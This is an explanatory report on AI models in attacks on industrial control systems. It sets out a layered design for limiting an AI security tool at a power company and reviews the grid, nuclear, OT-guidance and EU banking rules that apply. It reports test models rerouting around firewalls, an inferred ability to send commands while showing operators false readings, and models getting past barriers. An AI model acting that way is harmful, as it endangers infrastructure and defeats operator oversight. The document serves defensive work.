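Attackers have also caused physical disruption without any known use of AI. Help Net Security reports that in the six months before its article, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. In May, the industrial security company Dragos described an intruder who had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible route to the control systems, but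 Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached those systems.

### Which defences slowed the models

In Booz Allen's test, firewalls, separation between zones and security software on individual machines delayed some actions and blocked others. One controller initially rejected a stop command. In another case, a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often then changed their method or looked for another route.

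Local control is a useful defence because a motor in that mode normally accepts commands only from the panel beside it. If changing the mode requires turning a physical switch, software on the network can't change it. Staff also have to turn the switch back afterwards. In the 2017 Triton attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, the intruders could reprogram the safety controllers because somebody had left the key switch in the programming position.

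The weakest point in the test network was a SCADA gateway, a machine that passes data and commands between the operators and the equipment. It already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, so access to the gateway gave access to all of them. The model also reported that it could send commands while making the operators' screens display false information. Eurasia Review stresses that this was an inference and that nobody deceived a real operator with false measurements.

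The gateway shows a limit of network separation. In Food Engineering, Scott Reynolds says that a plant following the IEC 62443 standards should have "little risk from embedded AI" because it blocks any communication it hasn't explicitly allowed. But a plant has to allow connections like those 14 because its operators use them to run the equipment. A rule that permits a connection doesn't usually distinguish between commands the operators want and ones they don't, so the plant also needs limits on commands.

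Separation also fails when somebody configures it wrongly. In AISI's Zero Energy test, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outer ones, according to Help Net Security. AISI had built the network with a specialist security company and the NCSC had helped review its design, so a small utility is unlikely to do better at avoiding such mistakes.

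The models became harder to notice when they used the equipment's own protocols and connections the plant already trusted. Booz Allen therefore recommends watching for changes to controllers and industrial functions. Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial control equipment, gives similar advice in Food Engineering. An unexpected change can be a sign of an intruder even when it comes from an authenticated account, and the plant can check other records to see whether it was normal maintenance. Booz Allen also recommends removing default and reused passwords, restricting remote access, and keeping tested backups of controller programs and settings.

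### A design for a power company

A power company might want an AI security tool to look for flaws in its substations and suggest repairs. The company would like to make the repairs quickly, but a wrong command could open a breaker and cut power to a town. It can build limits on the tool into its own network.

A data diode sends a copy of the network traffic, the controllers' settings and the event records out of the substation network. Nothing can come back through the diode, so neither a mistake by the tool nor a stolen account gives anyone a route to a breaker. The data is delayed by only seconds. The larger drawback is that the tool can't query devices and may never detect one that rarely communicates.

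The tool analyses the data in a separate zone outside the control network, so the breakers and relays keep working if it crashes, needs an update or loses its licence. It can still read data there, which is much of the useful work. In Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, the security company's chief executive, Dan Gunter, discusses an industrial investigation that would have taken one of his best analysts about 120 hours. A frontier model produced a solid first pass in about ten minutes. Gunter and the Anthropic executive in the discussion both have products to sell, and somebody still has to check the first pass. But even if checking took two working days, the model would save more than 100 hours.

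The tool's credential lets it read only the exported data. Changing equipment requires a different credential, which only the command gateway has. The gateway is a small program inside the substation network that contains no AI. To make a repair, an engineer takes the tool's proposal to a workstation inside the substation network and enters it there, which might take ten minutes. An outsider who took over the tool could read sensitive data and write misleading proposals, but could not change any equipment.

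The command gateway accepts only commands on an allow-list. The list might let an engineer disable an unused account, close an unused network port or restore a network switch to its last approved settings. It would not include operating a breaker or changing a relay's protection settings, so the gateway would reject those commands no matter who had approved them. The company could also limit changes to one device at a time, which would keep a mistake from spreading to every substation. Listed commands take no longer than before, but a new kind of repair has to wait, perhaps for weeks, until the company has tested it and added it to the list.

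Two people then approve each change, one from security and one from operations. Both see the same device, command and expected effect, and each signs the request with a hardware key. The gateway carries out only the exact request they signed, and only within the next 30 minutes. A dishonest employee therefore can't make a change alone, and the person from operations may know something that isn't in the tool's data, such as that a crew is working on the line. Approval might take ten minutes during the day and an hour at night.

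This step can easily overwhelm the approvers. If the tool proposes 200 changes a day and each of the two approvers spends three minutes on every change, they need 20 hours a day between them. They would soon start signing without reading. The company should therefore have the tool rank its findings and submit only the most important ones, even though some flaws will stay open longer.

Finally, the gateway sends a record of every request, approval and result over a one-way link to a log server on which the tool has no account. Each record includes a hash that depends on the previous one, as in attestation, so deleting or editing a record later breaks the chain of hashes. A log server administrator could recalculate the whole chain to hide a change, so the company should send the latest hash to its auditor every day. The log doesn't delay or block any action, but it gives investigators reliable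 evidence.

The times in this table are rough estimates for the example.

| Part | Main failure it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Outward diode | A hijacked or faulty tool sends commands to equipment | Seconds, though the tool can't query devices |
| Analysis outside the control zone | A crash or shutdown of the tool disrupts the grid | Almost none |
| Separate read and write credentials | An outsider who takes over the tool changes equipment | About 10 minutes to enter each proposal |
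| Allow-list of commands | An authorised user orders a dangerous change | None for listed commands, up to weeks for new ones |
| Two-person approval | One employee misuses the tool's proposals | 10 minutes by day, an hour at night |
| Protected logs | Someone hides misuse afterwards | None |

In the power company's design, the command gateway enforces the approvals, and the model can't skip them because it has no means of making the change. This matters because if a model has the write credential and is only told to ask first, the limit works only if the model follows the instruction. Booz Allen's models had to stop and ask before they did anything dangerous, and they evidently complied. But in July OpenAI's models got around stronger barriers than an instruction.

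The design does little about the other failures that worry a vendor. An engineer could still use an exploit elsewhere, and an administrator could still copy unencrypted weights. The company can cancel an employee's credentials within a minute, but it has no reason to cut itself off when the vendor withdraws permission. It can also loosen any part of the design, and the vendor may never find out.

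### Emergencies and safety systems

An attack that reaches the control zone in 16 minutes could be over before the night-time approval arrives. The company therefore needs a few defensive actions that require no approval. Cutting the substation's links to the outside is the best candidate, because relays and breakers keep working without them. The IEC 62443 standards call this "island mode". In Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems and recover them while critical services continue.

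Automatic disconnection has its own risks. A false alarm would leave the control centre unable to see or operate the substation until staff arrived, and an attacker might trigger the alarm on purpose. The company could reduce these risks by requiring a person to approve any disconnections beyond the first one or two substations.

Plant engineers rightly object that safety systems can't wait for anyone's approval. A protective relay has to trip its breaker within a fraction of a second of detecting a fault, or equipment may burn out and people may be hurt. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026), a Booz Allen article, treats safety and availability as non-negotiable when an operator adds security controls. IEC 62443 includes two-person approval among its strictest requirements, but warns against using it where an immediate response protects people, such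 as an emergency shutdown.

The objection applies to a safety system's actions, not to changes in its settings. The relay should trip within a fraction of a second, without human approval. Nobody needs to change its settings that quickly, so an engineer can wait for a second signature before doing so. The AI tool should have no part in either. Its allow-list contains no command that reaches the relay, and the relay works without the tool.

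If a flaw is already being exploited and the second approver doesn't answer the phone, the company might let a shift supervisor approve a listed command alone. The gateway would sound an alarm, record the override and end it after an hour. A dishonest supervisor could abuse this, but would have to explain the override the next morning.

### What the sector rules require

No industry has a rule written for AI security tools, but several existing rules would affect how a company installs one.

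| Rules | Binding? | Main relevant demands | Who checks | Cost of a breach | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Only where a contract or law adopts it | Zones, conduits, access limits, logs | Customers or certification bodies | A lost certificate or contract | No specific rules |
| NERC CIP | Yes, for the North American high-voltage grid | A protected perimeter, controlled remote access, patching, logs | NERC, its regional bodies and government regulators | In the US, over $1.5 million per violation per day at most | No specific rules |
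| US nuclear cyber rule | Yes, for licensed power reactors | Protection of safety, security and emergency systems | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fines of over $300,000 per violation per day at most, or an order to shut down | No specific rules |
| 2025 joint guidance on AI in OT | No | Risk assessment, testing and human oversight of AI | Nobody | None | Its whole subject |
| DORA | Yes, for most EU financial firms | Risk management, testing, supplier contracts, exit plans | National supervisors, or the European Central Bank for the largest euro-area banks | Penalties set by each country | No specific rules |

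#### IEC 62443

IEC 62443 lets a plant choose a security level from 1 to 4 for each zone, based on how capable an attacker it expects. Level 2 requires denying network traffic by default, level 3 adds island mode, and level 4 adds two-person approval and logs on write-once media. The standards contain most of the power company's design, but a company that aimed for level 2 could leave out the parts most useful against a strong model.

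#### The North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them in the United States. The standards classify computer systems as high, medium or low impact, according to how much damage their failure could do to the grid. A company must set up an electronic perimeter around the higher-impact systems, give a reason for each connection it allows and refuse the rest. Remote users must connect through an intermediate machine with encryption and multi-factor authentication.

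The CIP standards give companies a good reason to keep an AI tool outside the control network. A server inside the network's perimeter must meet many of the same requirements as the equipment around it, including those on patches, passwords and configuration changes. A server outside generally avoids most of these, unless its job is to control or monitor access to the perimeter. Companies must still protect sensitive information about their grid systems wherever it goes, so they can't simply upload every substation's settings to a hosted model.

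The standard CIP-003-9, which took effect on 1 April 2026, extended some protection to smaller sites. Power companies whose low-impact sites allow vendors to connect remotely must be able to identify those connections, disable them and detect malicious traffic on them. If an AI vendor connected remotely to a small substation to maintain its tool, the power company would need a way to disconnect the vendor.

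Patching deadlines for grid companies look slow compared with the speed of attacks that use new AI models. A company must check for relevant security patches at least every 35 days and then has another 35 days to install them or plan another way to reduce the risk. It could therefore leave a known flaw open for 70 days, or longer with a plan, and still comply. Written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in June that AI agents let attackers take advantage of slow patching, overstretched security teams and the time people need to respond. Grid companies have reasons to delay, because a faulty patch can cause an outage and some equipment can be restarted only during planned maintenance. It is therefore safer to make unpatched devices hard for attackers to reach than to rush patches.

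The CIP standards cover the high-voltage network and the larger power stations. They leave out most local distribution lines and don't apply to water utilities. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to states' inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the plan that October after several states and water associations sued. Federal law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computer systems, but doesn't require them to install anything like the power company's design.

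#### Nuclear power stations

The main US nuclear cyber rule dates from 2009. It requires each nuclear power station to provide "high assurance" that the computers involved in safety, security and emergency response are protected from cyberattacks. The operator writes a security plan, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it, and the plan becomes part of the station's licence.

The NRC's guidance comes closest to requiring the first part of the power company's design. It describes a series of security levels and allows data to flow only outwards from the most protected ones, typically through a data diode. A station could therefore send readings out for an AI tool to analyse, but a tool that sent commands in would conflict with the guidance. Any repair would have to go through the station's normal procedures for maintenance and portable drives, which take much longer than ten minutes,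 as nuclear operators already expect.

These requirements may change. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. The 2009 rule doesn't mention AI, but the NRC has published a strategy for dealing with it and a joint paper with British and Canadian regulators on its use in nuclear facilities.

#### The joint guidance on AI

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from several other countries published guidance on using AI safely in operational technology (OT). They advise operators to understand how AI can fail, decide whether a task needs it, test it before use and make sure people can intervene. They prefer designs that push data out of the control network over ones that let an AI system connect to it, and they advise against letting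 language models make safety decisions.

The power company's design follows this advice closely, but operators aren't required to follow it. The guidance deals mainly with AI that helps run or maintain a plant and doesn't address who should have a model that can attack one. A separate guide by CISA and its partners covers zero trust in OT, an approach that checks the identity and permissions behind every connection, including those from inside the network. According to DoD CIO, the Pentagon's information technology office, the guide's main subjects include zones and conduits, supply-chain risks and control over identities.

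#### Banks in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. Its rules apply to AI tools as they do to any other information technology. A bank must record, test and approve changes to its systems, report major incidents, and be able to cut or divide its network connections instantly to stop a problem from spreading. Having two people approve each change would be one way to comply with the rule on changes, but DORA doesn't require it.

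Under DORA, a bank that relies on a hosted model for an important function needs a contract that gives the bank and its supervisor rights of access and audit. It also needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting its own services. The German bank that lost access to Fable 5 in June would have needed such a plan if it had used the model for an important function. These requirements directly address the risk that someone else withdraws the tool, which the rules for power and nuclear operators barely cover.

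DORA also requires some larger banks to undergo a realistic simulated attack at least every three years. An AI security tool could do part of this work, but the bank would still need human testers who met DORA's requirements on skill, conduct and insurance. Red Team Access to Claude would suit this work better than the defensive tier alone.

European authorities can supervise the most important technology suppliers directly. They can fine a supplier that doesn't cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models. If a bank used Claude through Amazon's cloud, the authorities would therefore supervise Amazon directly, while Anthropic would be bound only through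 the bank's contract.

#### Stricter deadlines

According to ExecutiveBiz, Booz Allen wants each industry to have enforceable deadlines by which operators of critical infrastructure must show they are ready for attacks that use AI. Such deadlines would create customers for Booz Allen, but the proposal has some merit because none of the binding rules takes account of how capable the attacker's model or the operator's own tool is. Deadlines would help American water utilities most, since they are the least regulated and have recently suffered several attacks, though they also have the fewest people to do the work.

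### Who would do the approving?

Small operators often lack the staff for the power company's design. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one qualified person on duty at all times takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. Keeping two approvers on duty around the clock would take about ten people, which a town water utility with one IT manager doesn't have.

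Even much larger organisations have this difficulty. Booz Allen (2026) asked more than 100 US federal officials involved in IT and cybersecurity about the biggest obstacle to zero trust in OT. Among the answers about people and operations, a shortage of staff came first with 37%, compared with 19% for the need to keep systems running. Because these figures come from federal officials, they may understate the problem at a rural utility.

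OpenAI's subsidies help small utilities pay for tools but don't provide staff to approve changes overnight. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that a coalition of companies should help secure the older control systems at municipal water systems and electric utilities. The coalition would make some security tools open source and provide money and expertise as needed.

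Several utilities could also share an approver. The operator already on shift at each plant would be one of the two people, and an on-call security engineer serving ten plants would be the other. The engineer shouldn't need a network connection to the plant, because the design is meant to block that route. The operator could read the details of the change over the phone, and the engineer would enter them into a small device that calculates a code. The operator would then type the code into the gateway, where it would work only for that change. Some banks have long used similar devices to approve payments.

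The smallest utilities would do better to leave out the write path. The tool would read exported data and list problems, and a contractor would fix them at the next scheduled visit. The utility would need no command gateway, allow-list or second approver. Some repairs would wait for weeks, so the utility would have to decide straight away from the list which remote connections to switch off in the meantime.

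A small utility also can't build its own laboratory to test whether a tool stays within its limits, but the US Energy Department may be able to help. In July 2026 its cybersecurity office, CESER (2026), and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for evaluating language models and AI agents in power systems and other OT. If the department published results for particular tools, a utility could at least avoid one that had tried to get around its restrictions in testing.
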